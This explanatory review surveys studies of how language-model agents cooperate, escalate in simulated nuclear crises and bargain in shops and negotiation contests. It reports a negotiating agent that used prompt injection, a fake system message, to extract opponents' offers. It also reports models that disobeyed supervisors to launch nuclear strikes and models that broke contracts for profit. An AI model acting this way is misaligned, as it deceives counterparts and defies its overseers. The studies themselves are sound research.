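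In this comparison, each company's own model turned its strategies into code, so differences in programming skill could look like differences in temperament. *Not a Monolith* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026), a follow-up on four Chinese models, used GPT-5.4 Mini to write the code for all of them. With the direct prompt, aggression took over in 1% of simulations for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max and 9% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, with models from Moonshot and Zhipu in between. That share never exceeded 23% with any prompt. Self-critique again raised the index for every model.

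Qwen's aggressive strategies were the most uncompromising and almost never cooperated. They earned 43% as much as its cooperative strategies, the lowest ratio among the four Chinese models. In 1,000-round matches against opponents that retaliate, such strategies mostly produce long runs of mutual defection.

### Larger groups

All of these games have two players, so an agent can respond to a defection by withholding cooperation from the defector. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), agents could not target a defector this way because they played in groups of four or 64 and saw only how many members had cooperated in the previous round.

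In one of the three games, each member could keep a unit or contribute it to a pool, which the experimenters doubled and shared equally. In a group of four, a contributor got back half a unit from its own contribution. In a group of 64, it got back about 0.03 and so lost nearly the whole unit. In the second game, at least half the group had to contribute to prevent a disaster, and the third was about restraint in using a shared resource such as a forest.

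Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini wrote strategies under instructions to be either selfish or collective, meaning concerned with the group's welfare. In the simulation, 512 users then tended to copy the model and attitude of users who earned more. After 2,000 generations, these shares of users had a collective agent:

| Game | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Shared pool | 40% | 11% |
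| Preventing a disaster | 18% | 9% |
| Shared resource | 56% | 19% |

In the shared-pool game, groups of four achieved 65% of the possible gains and groups of 64 achieved 4%. The researchers think small groups helped because some of them contained only collective agents by chance. If half the users have collective agents, about one in 16 groups of four will contain only those agents, while a group of 64 almost never will. This is a weak, accidental form of the assortment that protects doves. An agent also gives up less by contributing in a small group, which must have helped.

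These results differ greatly from the two-player results, probably more because of the games than the models. GPT-5.4 Mini, whose aggressive strategies rarely won in pairs, supplied most of the selfish agents that took over the first two games in groups of 64. Reciprocators did well in pairs because they could make an individual defector worse off for defecting. In a large anonymous group, an agent that stops contributing punishes everyone, and the free rider loses little.

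Mutation also affects how to read the final shares. In each generation, every user had a 0.25% chance of switching attitude at random, which on its own would push the population towards half selfish and half collective. Some of the collective agents left in the large groups may therefore have been recent mutants that selection had not yet removed. Because this bias lowers the selfish share, it doesn't undermine the finding that selfish agents dominate. The two-player simulations had no mutation, and each stopped when a single attitude remained, so they can't show whether a cooperative population would later drift towards unconditional cooperation and let defectors back in, as reciprocators can in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

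### Temperament, wording or memory

The 2025 and 2026 experiments with written strategies compare instructions more than the models' own dispositions. The researchers asked for aggressive or cooperative strategies, and selection then acted on what the models wrote. The models influenced the strategies through how they interpreted the request and how well they carried it out.

The wording around the request mattered at least as much as the choice of model. With the direct prompt, aggressive takeovers ranged from 2% to 14% across the four newer Western models. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone, they ranged from 2% to 23% across the three prompts. Individual words seem to matter less than the overall framing. Willis, Zhao and colleagues used four synonyms for each attitude, such as "altruistic" and "benevolent", and strategies written for synonyms were nearly always more alike than strategies written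 for opposites.

Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournaments are better evidence of temperament, because every model received the same prompt, with no instruction to be kind. OpenAI's model still cooperated more than Google's in all seven, including two tournaments with the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Flash. But a stable tendency to cooperate need not be a preference for peace. The models were instructed to get the highest possible score, so cooperating in a game that would probably end at once was a mistake. In one explanation of its move, GPT-4o mini mentioned the 75% chance of ending and then argued that cooperating could build trust. Gemini once cooperated after miscalculating the expected length of a match as four rounds instead of 1.33. A model that understood the game and still cooperated, accepting a lower score, would be a better test of whether selection removes conciliatory agents.

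GPT-4o mini's argument also resembles the standard lesson of Axelrod's tournaments, applied where it doesn't hold. Language models are trained on a great deal of writing about this game. Willis and colleagues found in 2025 that even the disguised prompt produced strategies from game theory, so the success of the cooperative strategies may partly repeat Axelrod's result with human entrants. Payne and Alloui-Cros reply that models with access to the same literature played very differently, and that random endings and unfamiliar opponents leave little to memorise. The differences in play show that the models were not all reproducing one answer, but different models could still have learned different strategies from the same literature.

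The ranking of companies changes from one experiment to the next, which is evidence against the idea that companies give their models a lasting temperament. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) ran an early experiment of this kind with a game in which players could give up resources to help others. Zúñiga Bolívar reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, Gemini 1.5 Flash came second and GPT-4o came last. In the later two-player experiments, OpenAI's small models looked more cooperative than Google's. In the shared-pool game, Gemini's selfish strategies cooperated far more than the other models' selfish strategies until the last round.

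Vallinder and Hughes also used only one model in each population, and they note that mixed populations are far more likely in practice. A model that cooperates well with its own copies over many generations may still do badly once a competitor's agents arrive. The written-strategy experiments on pairs also drew each population's strategies from only one model, so they have the same limitation.

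## A restrained model in simulated nuclear crises

In the harshest prisoner's dilemma tournament, most matches ended before GPT-4o mini could retaliate. A restrained model has time to respond in a longer conflict, but its opponent also has time to learn that it rarely does. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) studied longer conflicts by simulating nuclear crises. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each model played each rival six times and a copy of itself once.

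### How the game worked

Each turn, both models announced an action and then chose one, which didn't have to match the announcement. Neither saw what the other had announced or done until the turn was over. They picked from 30 options. Payne's program gave each option a number, but the models saw only the descriptions.

| Hidden number | Options |
|---|---|
| −95 to −5 | Eight concessions, from complete surrender to symbolic gestures |
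| 0 | Return all forces to their positions before the crisis |
| 3 to 100 | Diplomatic protests, sanctions and conventional war |
| 125 to 350 | Nuclear warnings, deployments, tests and threats |
| 450 to 725 | Tactical nuclear strikes and attacks on military bases |
| 850 and 950 | Threats to destroy cities |
| 1000 | Nuclear attack on the capital and population centres |

The side that escalated further in a turn gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two numbers. A lead of 5 points won the game outright. Nine games could run up to 40 turns. In the other 12, the scenario set a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, and whoever held more territory at the deadline won.

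### How opponents used GPT-5.2's restraint

| Model | Wins and losses, no deadline | Average action | Wins and losses, deadline | Average action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 187 | 2–4 | 198 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 78 | 6–2 | 200 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 183 | 3–5 | 180 |

Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 mostly announced mild actions and then carried them out. It lost three games to Claude and one to Gemini. Payne concludes that opponents escalated because they trusted it not to respond in kind.

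One of GPT-5.2's losses to Claude came in a scenario where both sides' allies were watching for signs of weakness. GPT-5.2 had the larger nuclear arsenal. On turn 13 it warned that it would "respond with appropriate measures" if Claude advanced further or used nuclear weapons, but its action was only to announce that it was considering nuclear weapons (125). Claude launched a tactical nuclear strike (450) in the same turn, reasoning privately that GPT-5.2 had retreated from a nuclear threat on turn 10 and so lacked "true resolve". The fighting escalated to a nuclear attack on a military base in the opponent's homeland (575), and Claude won on turn 19.

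Claude was reacting to empty threats as well as to restraint. Over the tournament, GPT-5.2 made 241 threats of the form "if you do this, we will do that", while Claude made 34. When GPT-5.2's actions didn't match its announcements, the actions were usually milder. An equally restrained model that made fewer threats might have given Claude less reason to think it was weak, though the game can't show whether Claude would have attacked it anyway.

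By the game's scoring, Claude exploited GPT-5.2. Claude took more because it predicted little resistance. A tougher player would probably have done better in GPT-5.2's place, since a second Claude would have had a roughly even chance of winning. But the scoring leaves out most of what a government would care about. When Claude played its own copy, one side chose a campaign of nuclear strikes on turn 5, and the game was over by turn 7. Two copies of GPT-5.2, in a different scenario, did each other little harm, like doves that meet only doves. They played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear warnings and finished half a point apart.

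### What changed under deadlines

GPT-5.2 won six of its eight games with deadlines, including all three against Claude. The median of its highest action in each game rose from 175 to 900.

In a 12-turn standoff over a disputed territory, Claude led by 3.98 points on turn 11 and needed about one more to win. GPT-5.2 had not followed through on a nuclear threat, and Claude thought GPT-5.2's resolve might be weakening. Claude expected a nuclear test at most (250). Instead, GPT-5.2 threatened to destroy cities (850), which gained it enough territory to win outright.

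Gemini made a similar mistake in a 20-turn game in which each side believed the other was trying to overthrow its government. On turn 18, GPT-5.2 announced a nuclear threat but carried out only a conventional attack. On turn 19, Gemini predicted all-out conventional war. GPT-5.2, which was behind on territory, chose several tactical nuclear strikes (725). A random accident built into the game then turned these strikes into an attack on Gemini's capital and cities (1000).

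Payne describes GPT-5.2 as turning its reputation for restraint into a weapon, but leaves open whether it did so on purpose. The evidence for a deliberate trap is weak. GPT-5.2 announced the strikes it chose on turn 19, and Gemini was surprised only because announcements stayed hidden until the turn ended. The reasoning Payne quotes is about the deadline and the risk of defeat.

The opponents had inferred too much from GPT-5.2's earlier behaviour. For most of each game, it could hold back and still have a chance to recover later, so its restraint in those turns was poor evidence of what it would do when no turns were left. Early cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma is similarly poor evidence of what a player will do in the last round. A counterpart that pushes a restrained agent towards certain defeat may remove its reason for restraint.

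GPT-5.2's willingness to strike also didn't deter its opponents, because they didn't know about it. Claude and Gemini kept pressing until GPT-5.2 used or threatened to use nuclear weapons, which would be bad for both sides in any real crisis. An agent that will stop yielding at some point is safer for everyone if its counterparts know where that point is.

### Conciliatory or only slow to escalate

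No model chose any of the eight concessions in about 650 decisions. The mildest action any model took, returning all forces to their original positions, made up 6.9% of choices. Payne (2026), in *Shall we play a game?*, writes that losing models "escalated or died trying". The models also never tried to calm things down by explaining that an escalation was unintended, which would have required less of them than a concession. Accidents made a model's action more severe 46 times, and each time the program told only that model and prompted it to consider telling the other side.

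GPT-5.2 therefore wasn't conciliatory in the sense of conceding. It lost territory because it avoided nuclear escalation, but it never offered any. It wasn't peaceful either. Without a deadline, its actions averaged 78, close to the value for a full-scale conventional assault (80), although that average mixes milder actions with nuclear warnings.

Some of GPT-5.2's losses also came from poor forecasting. Across the tournament, it underestimated its opponents' next action by 43 points on average, while Claude's forecasts had almost no bias. GPT-5.2 interpreted Claude's habit of going further than it had announced as a lack of self-control, but Claude's private reasoning shows that at least some of this was deliberate. To the extent that GPT-5.2's restraint came from such misjudgments, it was a mistake that better forecasting might remove.

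Payne suggests that GPT-5.2's restraint came from reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that rewards a model for answers people rate highly. If raters prefer harmless-sounding answers, a model might learn to avoid escalation even where escalation would win. Payne had no access to OpenAI's training data and presents this as a hypothesis.

A later experiment makes it unlikely that GPT-5.2 has a general aversion to nuclear weapons. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) asked nine models to advise a nuclear power in the final round of a conflict with a country that had no nuclear weapons and couldn't retaliate. GPT-5.2 recommended a launch in all 90 runs in English, including 30 in which its side was already winning easily.

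The two results are consistent if GPT-5.2 held back in Payne's game mainly because its opponent could strike back. That would make it cautious rather than conciliatory, and a weaker party could not rely on its restraint. But Touchent described the decision to models as a move in a board game and told them that their leaders expected them to win, which may have encouraged launches. Small changes to the prompt also had large effects on some models. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was winning easily, it launched in 40% of English runs. It launched in 93% when told to write out its analysis in English, and in 37% when told to write it in Japanese.

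### Deadlines, scoring and accidents

The games with deadlines also had more alarming scenarios, which may have changed GPT-5.2's behaviour instead of the deadline. In one, the models were told that the side that struck first would probably survive and the other would face annihilation. Another included the statement that "all options must be considered". Payne acknowledges that the design can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the rest of the scenario. He mentions that GPT-5.2 still held back in earlier rounds of the first-strike scenario that had no enforced deadline. That would suggest the deadline was the cause, but he doesn't list these rounds among the open-ended games.

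Claude and Gemini's average level of escalation hardly changed between the two sets of games, so the scenarios didn't make every model more aggressive. Even under deadlines, GPT-5.2 escalated only about as much on average as they did. Its success may have depended more on when it escalated than on how much.

The scoring made restraint look worse than it might be in a real crisis. A side gained territory only by escalating more than its opponent, and its gain was the opponent's loss. Fighting wore down both sides' forces, but the scoring didn't reward either side for avoiding a nuclear war. A side that conceded automatically lost territory to an opponent that conceded less, so the models may have refused to concede only because it wouldn't help them. Escalation could gain territory even when it didn't make the opponent back down. After a model used nuclear weapons, its opponent de-escalated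 in just 4 of 28 cases.

The accidents pushed results in the same direction. Once a model chose nuclear warnings or anything stronger, there was a 5% to 15% chance that an accident would raise its action by one to three steps. *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that accidents could only escalate a conflict. Accidents caused two of the tournament's three full-scale nuclear attacks. GPT-5.2 had chosen 725 in one game and 950 in the other, and it won both. It might have won without the accidents, since Gemini predicted something milder each time. Counting the actions GPT-5.2 chose in those two games, rather than the accidental ones, would lower its median peak under deadlines from 900 to about 790, which is still far above 175.

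The sample is small, and three of the four open-ended losses were to the same opponent. If GPT-5.2's six wins and six losses against other models had been distributed at random across its games, all four open-ended games would have been losses about 3% of the time. So the contrast is probably not just luck, but we can't infer its cause from this calculation. Some of Payne's figures also conflict. One table lists five open-ended losses for GPT-5.2 instead of four, and a footnote lists Claude as the winner of a deadline game that the main results count as a GPT-5.2 win.

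Press coverage focused instead on the share of games with at least one tactical nuclear use. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) quotes Payne as saying that this share was 95%. According to the LessWrong post, no model chose tactical nuclear use or anything stronger in more than 11% of its actions. Semafor's *AI chatbots show hawkish tendencies in war simulations* (2026) adds that the scenarios were extreme and that the companies' top-tier models might have played differently.

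### Other wargames with language models

Earlier studies also found that models escalate, though they provide less evidence about exploitation. Stanford HAI's *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* (2024) describes a wargame in which all five models tested escalated in ways that were hard to predict, in some cases to nuclear use. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) summarises a 2025 study of 12 models in which better reasoning did not reduce such behaviour. Some models disobeyed their supervisor's orders and launched nuclear strikes.

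The text that models learn from could help explain why the models in Payne's game made threats but never offered a concession. Panda and Reddie (2026) argue in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that writing on nuclear strategy is full of threats and resolve, and has much less on how to end a war or tolerate a defeat. Governments also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons in public, because deterrence depends on it.

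League and Dawson (2026), of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, propose in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that the game's goals matter more. They simulated a border crisis between two nuclear powers played by AI. When the players set their own aims, they found ways out of the crisis, even after one side received additional nuclear weapons. When the researchers instead told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons. The researchers ran each version only a few times. Their players also described moves in their own words, whereas Payne's chose from a list, so the difference between the two studies could have more than one cause. Still, a model that looks aggressive may be following an instruction to win, and the same model might settle if its principal asked only for an acceptable outcome.

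A much larger study found less escalation. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, gave eight models, including GPT-5.2, multiple-choice questions based on 76 escalation scenarios written by experts. The models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of their answers, depending on the model. Three of the eight did so more often when the prompt also described a threat to the state's survival and raised the option of a nuclear strike.

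Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, and a model gave the same answer each time on only 43% of the escalation prompts. This inconsistency weakens any claim about a model's temperament based on a few games, because a different choice on one turn can change the rest of the game. It would also make a model's restraint riskier for an opponent to exploit. But both this study and Touchent's tested only single decisions, so neither could show whether an opponent would learn to take advantage of a restrained model. Payne has released the code for his game, but nobody seems to have published a rerun with later models.

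## AI agents that sell and bargain

In 2025 Anthropic had Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco lunchroom, where employees could bargain with the model for real goods. Claude chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over Slack, an office chat system. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, restocked the shelves. The shop lost money in its first phase. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase that did better.

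### Claude's shop

The first shopkeeper was Claude Sonnet 3.7. Customers talked it into handing out discount codes, and it let many others use those discounts to lower prices it had already quoted. It gave some items away, including a bag of crisps and a tungsten cube. One employee's light-hearted request for a tungsten cube had started a fashion for metal objects, and Claude quoted prices for them without checking what they cost. Anthropic reports that the shop's steepest loss came from many metal cubes that Claude bought and then priced below cost.

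When an employee asked why the shop offered a 25% staff discount although 99% of its customers were staff, Claude called this an excellent point. It announced a plan to end discount codes, then brought them back within days.

A tougher agent would clearly have done better on the cubes, because refusing to sell below cost would have earned zero instead of a loss. The discounts on other goods are harder to judge, because some customers might have walked away from a firmer seller, especially since the shop charged $3 for a Coke Zero next to a staff fridge where it was free.

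Other failures had little to do with being conciliatory. When one customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, Claude only promised to keep the request in mind. For a time it also told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. Claude did refuse orders for sensitive items and requests for instructions on making harmful substances, but it didn't treat a request for a discount as something to refuse. Anthropic guessed that training Claude to be a helpful assistant had made it too willing to agree.

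In the second phase, the company used newer models (Claude Sonnet 4.0, then 4.5) and gave the shopkeeper a manager, another AI agent called Seymour Cash. Weeks with a loss became rare. After the manager arrived, the shopkeeper gave about 80% fewer discounts and half as many free items.

The manager probably doesn't deserve much of the credit. It refused more than 100 requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many, or nearly 90% of the total. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. Both give up the whole price of an item, while most discounts give up only part of it. Anthropic suspects that the shop made money in spite of its manager, which ran on the same model as the shopkeeper and shared many of its weaknesses.

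Anthropic gives more credit to procedures. The shopkeeper now had to check prices and delivery times with its research tools before quoting them, which tended to raise the prices and lengthen the waits it quoted. The inventory system showed what each item had cost, and a new tool let the shop collect payment before ordering. Better prompts reduced the unwise discounts, and a separate agent took over custom merchandise. Customers had also begun to tire of asking for deals. With so many changes, nobody can say how much each one helped. But a rule that makes an agent look up its costs can protect it from selling at a loss without making it less friendly.

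Staff who set out to trick the shop could still do so. Some tried to buy gold bars below the market price. One claimed, without evidence, that a whole department had voted for a particular name for the manager. Claude believed this, then confused naming the manager with electing one, and announced that an employee called Mihir was the new chief executive. Both agents were also ready to agree in advance on a price for a large amount of onions, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts.

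The models believed the false vote because they were credulous, and mishandled the onion contract because they didn't know the law, so a tougher bargainer might have made the same mistakes. But Anthropic suspects that many of the shop's problems came from training the models to be helpful, which led them to make business decisions like "a friend who just wants to be nice".

### People facing cooperative machines

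Anthropic's employees may have pushed Claude harder than they would have pushed a human shopkeeper. Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithm exploitation*, ran nine experiments in which people played games such as the prisoner's dilemma with either another person or an AI agent. People expected the AI to cooperate about as much as a person would, but cooperated with it less. They held back only when it served their own interests, so distrust of the machine doesn't explain the difference. They felt guilty about exploiting people but not about exploiting AI.

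Soft-bargaining AI agents could lack one of the protections that soft bargainers have among people. In Keiffer and Deutsch's experiments, people spared the pacifist most often when the wording made clear how much a defection would hurt. A counterpart who feels no guilt towards software has less reason to hold back, however clearly the agent explains the harm.

*Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) found that people in the United States exploited artificial agents more than they exploited people, while people in Japan treated the two about equally.

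Incentives can also lead people to cooperate with supposed machines as much as with supposed humans. Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners assumed to be machines*, using a repeated group game with nearly 2,000 people. Letting players either reward or punish each other raised cooperation with supposed machines, but people still cooperated more with partners they took to be human. The difference disappeared only when players could do both.

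An agent's own behaviour also affects how much people cooperate with it, though being more helpful may not win more cooperation. In *Large Language Models Overcome the Machine Penalty When Acting Fairly but Not When Acting Selfishly or Altruistically*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2024) gave language models three characters. One tried to help its human partner, one cared only about itself, and one balanced both sides' interests while slightly favouring its own. Only the third got as much cooperation from people as people gave each other, even though it occasionally broke its promises. People came to see cooperation as normal with this agent, but not with the one that tried to help them.

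### Warmth and dominance in the MIT competition

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether courtesy is useful when both negotiators are machines and there is no guilt to rely on. It used a competition modelled on Axelrod's tournaments. The 278 participants, from over 40 countries, wrote instructions for AI negotiators, which then held 180,098 negotiations with each other. In the final round, each agent met every other agent twice in each of several roles and settings. One setting was the sale of a chair, where only the price was at stake. The other two, a rental contract and a job offer, had several terms, so both sides could gain by giving way on what mattered less to them.

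The researchers had another language model, GPT-4.5, read each set of instructions and score it from 0 to 100 on two traits. Warmth meant being friendly and sympathetic and understanding the other side's needs without judging them. Dominance meant being assertive and firm and arguing for one's own interests. One of the researchers rated some of the instructions independently as a check. An agent could score high on both traits, or low on both. The analysis then fitted an equation of the form

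outcome = b₀ + b₁ × warmth + b₂ × dominance + error,

so b₁ describes how results differ between warmer and colder agents that are equally dominant. For whether a deal happened at all, the researchers used a version of the equation suited to yes-or-no outcomes.

| Outcome | Warmer agents | More dominant agents |
|---|---|---|
| Deals closed | More | Fewer |
| Value claimed in the chair sale, counting failed talks | More | More |
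| Own points in the other two settings, counting failed talks | More | No significant effect |
| Value created for both sides, counting failed talks | More | No significant effect |
| Own points in the other two settings, when there was a deal | Fewer | More |

Warm agents did well because they closed more deals. When the researchers looked only at talks that ended in agreement, warmth no longer had a significant effect on the value created, and warm agents earned fewer points than cold ones.

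The result in the last row of the table could arise because warm agents give too much away, or merely because they close hard deals that other agents lose. Suppose there are 70 easy negotiations worth 50 each to an agent and 20 hard ones worth 20 each. An agent that closes only the easy ones averages 50 per deal and earns 3,500 in total. An agent that closes both kinds averages about 43 per deal but earns 3,900, and it does just as well in the easy negotiations. Some of the warm agents may also have conceded more, but the comparison can't separate the two explanations.

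In the transcripts, warm agents asked more questions, thanked the other side more often and used more positive language. Talks with these features were more likely to end in a deal, which may explain how warmth helped. Dominant agents had longer conversations, and long conversations were more likely to fail. In the experiments with people, by contrast, warm messages drew tougher counter-offers. The difference may arise because software agents don't read friendliness as a sign that the other side will give in, or because the benefit of closing more deals outweighs the harm from tougher counter-offers.

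The researchers didn't assign warmth at random. Someone who knows a lot about negotiating may write instructions that are warmer and also better in other ways, and the estimated effect of warmth would then include some of the benefit of those other improvements. The scores also describe what participants asked for, which may differ from how their agents behaved.

Some of the best results had little to do with either trait. Before each negotiation, the overall winner, NegoMate, worked out its goals, how much each term mattered and when to walk away, according to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026). Another agent asked its opponents to list three offers, from their opening bid to their final one, in a message that looked like an instruction from the system running the talks. The agent promised that the answers "will not be visible to me". This trick, called prompt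 injection, made it one of the best at claiming value.

The trick works on agents that obey instructions from the wrong source, so a harsh agent can be as vulnerable as a gentle one. It did hurt the agent that used it on counterpart satisfaction, which the competition also counted and where the agent ranked in the bottom 12%. But the ratings came from the opposing AI agents, and a real victim that never noticed the trick might not hold it against anyone.

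### Hard bargaining and stronger models in Project Deal

The MIT agents bargained over imaginary goods. In December 2025, Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) had Claude trade the real belongings of 69 employees. Claude first interviewed each employee about what they wanted to sell or buy, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to negotiate. Each employee had a budget of $100. The agents then posted offers and haggled without checking back with the employees. In the market whose trades the employees later carried out, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

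Some people asked Claude to bargain hard, including one who told it to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". Others wanted their colleagues to think well of them. Instructions to bargain hard did not significantly affect whether an item sold. Sellers who gave these instructions got about $6 more for what they sold, but they had also asked for prices about $26 higher on average. After accounting for this, Anthropic found a difference of only about $1, which could easily be chance. Buyers who gave these instructions paid no less than others.

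Claude did respond to its instructions. One employee asked for an agent that talked like a cowboy down on his luck, and the agent kept up the act through its sales. An agent can evidently follow an instruction about style without this affecting the price.

Adjusting for asking prices may hide some of the gain from tough bargaining, though, because a high opening price is part of being a tough seller. If people who wanted a hard bargainer also set high prices for ordinary goods, some of the $6 came from toughness and the adjustment wrongly removes it, whereas the adjustment is right if they simply had better things to sell. The experiment also had few participants, and they chose their own negotiating styles, so hard instructions may have had a modest effect that it didn't detect. Anthropic notes that a 2025 experiment by Imas, Lee and Misra did find that the way people instruct their agents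 affects the results.

The choice of model mattered more. The company ran four versions of the market at once and didn't reveal until the end which one was real or how they differed. In two of them, every agent was Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each person's agent was equally likely to be Opus or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
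| Deals per person | About 2 more with Opus than with Haiku |
| Price when selling the same item | $2.68 higher with Opus |
| Price when buying the same item | $2.45 lower with Opus |
| Average price of all items | $20.05 |

These advantages equal 12% to 13% of the average price. In one case, the same seller and buyer traded the same broken folding bike in two markets. The Haiku agent sold it for $38 and the Opus agent for $65.

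Opus reached $65 when the seller proposed the midpoint between its own $75 and the buyer's $55. Splitting the difference badly hurt the buyer in the first section's invented example, but it did no harm here because neither side had opened with an extreme price. Opening prices again seem to explain part of the difference between the models. When selling a ruby, Opus asked $60 and several bidders pushed the price up to $65, while Haiku asked $40 and came down to $35. But Anthropic picked these cases as illustrations, and they may not be typical.

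People with Haiku, the weaker model, didn't notice that they were doing worse. They rated the fairness of their deals at 4.06 on a scale where 4 is perfectly fair, compared with 4.05 for people with Opus. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that could be due to chance. Owners who can't see that their agent gets poor terms have no reason to replace it.

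### How much language models concede

An agent's tone is a poor guide to how much it gives away, so researchers have also measured the offers themselves. Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, had 216 people play a trading game in groups of three. Each player started with ten chips of each colour. A green chip was worth $0.50 to everyone. For the other colours, each player had private values between $0.10 and $1.00, so two players could both gain by swapping chips they valued differently. Players took turns proposing trades, with three turns each. Groups of language models (GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both from 2024) then played the same games from the same starting positions.

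People tended to offer about as many chips as they asked for. The models often offered more than they requested, sometimes as many as five for one. Offering more chips is not necessarily a concession, since five chips worth $0.10 each are a good price for one worth $0.90. But the models' proposals also tended to earn them little, and would have left the proposer worse off more often than people's proposals would.

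Other models usually accepted these offers. In the version with three colours, GPT-4o's agents together got 62% of the possible gains, compared with 59% for people. Gemini's agents got between 42% and 45% across the versions. By conceding chips early, the models often lost the chance to make a better trade later.

Groups of specially written programs did best, with 74% to 80% of the possible gains. Each program estimated what the other players' chips were worth to them, then proposed the trade with the highest expected gain for itself, allowing for the chance of rejection. The other players often rejected its demands, but every answer improved its estimates, and it could make a new proposal on its next turn. In the MIT competition, by contrast, an agent whose talks broke down got nothing, which probably explains why demanding agents did so much better in the chip game. Although the programs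 demanded a lot, they accepted any offer that left them better off. Two such programs would have traded less if they had also refused modest gains.

Qian and colleagues tested people, models and programs in separate groups. Every model that gave away too much was therefore dealing with other models that did the same, so the losses partly cancelled out. The researchers warn that more demanding counterparts could exploit such models, and that people may bargain harder once they realise how readily a model concedes. Both are plausible, but the experiment didn't test them.

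Other research doesn't find language models soft in every way. *LLM Rationalis?* compared people with four language models, some of them bargaining in words and some only in numbers. People adapted smoothly to the other side's position and strategy. The models opened at the extremes of the range in which a deal was possible, regardless of how much bargaining power they had. The two studies used different tasks, but in both the models behaved the same way whatever the situation, which makes an agent too tough when its position is weak or too soft when it is strong.

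It also matters when an agent concedes. A standard rule for automated negotiators sets the lowest result that an agent will accept at each moment before a deadline T:

target at time t = floor + (opening target − floor) × (1 − (t/T)^(1/β)).

β controls how early the agent concedes. Suppose the seller of the machine in the first section opens at 100 and will accept no less than 60.

| β | Target halfway to the deadline |
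|---|---|
| 0.2 | 99 |
| 1 | 80 |
| 5 | 65 |

All three sellers will accept 60 at the deadline, so a buyer who waits until then does equally well against each. A buyer who settles halfway through pays 99 to the first, stubborn seller and only 65 to the last, so two agents with the same final limit can earn very different amounts. An agent that concedes early is therefore most at risk of selling for too little when the buyer is in a hurry to settle and would have paid more.

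### Keeping and breaking contracts

A soft offer is weak evidence that an agent will keep to a deal. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, Sajja and Zimmermann (2026) had language-model agents negotiate a catering contract as customer and supplier and then carry it out over several weeks. Prices changed, food spoiled and deliveries sometimes fell short. Nothing forced either side to pay or deliver as agreed.

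In 16% to 90% of runs, depending on the model and setting, the models broke their contracts for extra profit while their partners were keeping theirs. They still did so when the contracts became easier to fulfil, so promising too much can't have been the only cause. This is stronger evidence of exploitation than the chip game provides, because here the models actually took advantage of cooperative partners.

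Instructing the models not to break contracts, or adding institutional incentives, reduced the breach rate to between 2.8% and 13.1%, although the models then earned significantly less. A conciliatory agent can't write its counterpart's instructions, and the counterpart's owner loses money by adding a rule against breaking contracts. However, penalties or reputational damage can come from a third party and can make breaking a contract unprofitable for any owner.

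The study also describes three kinds of contractor as benchmarks. The first keeps the contract and does as well as it can within the terms. The second exploits a partner it expects to keep the contract. The third keeps the contract until the other side breaks it, and from then on plays as it would against an exploiter. The third is a conditional conciliator, and like Axelrod's unforgiving entrant it doesn't go back to cooperating. It still bears the loss from the first breach. Where deliveries sometimes fail by accident, it would also have to avoid mistaking those failures for cheating.

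Models could protect themselves earlier by writing better contracts, such as by including terms for what happens if prices rise or food spoils. Sajja and Zimmermann found that the models didn't add such terms unless prompted. In one highly uncertain setting, only three of nine pairs of models negotiated a contract that benefited both sides, and the models did worse than a simple negotiating rule. So a model can both write contracts that leave it exposed and cheat when carrying them out. A reputation for agreeable conversation would mislead its owner about the weak contracts and its partners about the cheating.

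### Friendly agents with firm limits

Two agents in the MIT competition show that an agent's manner can be separate from how much it demands. The creator of "The Art of the Deal" told it to use ruthless tactics and care only about winning. Other agents often walked away from it, so it had trouble claiming value. "Therapist 2.0" had instructions to think of itself as a therapist and build rapport above all else, but also to use what it learned by listening "to get every drop of value you can out of this deal". MIT Sloan reports that it was good at reaching deals and at claiming value in them.

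Therapist 2.0 was warm but not conciliatory, because its friendliness didn't commit it to giving anything up. The first shopkeeper at Anthropic was also friendly, but it gave way when customers pressed it for discounts. Walsh, in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, says that warm agents in the competition generally also needed to stand up for their own interests. Their success is therefore evidence that polite agents can do well, but weaker evidence about agents that readily concede.

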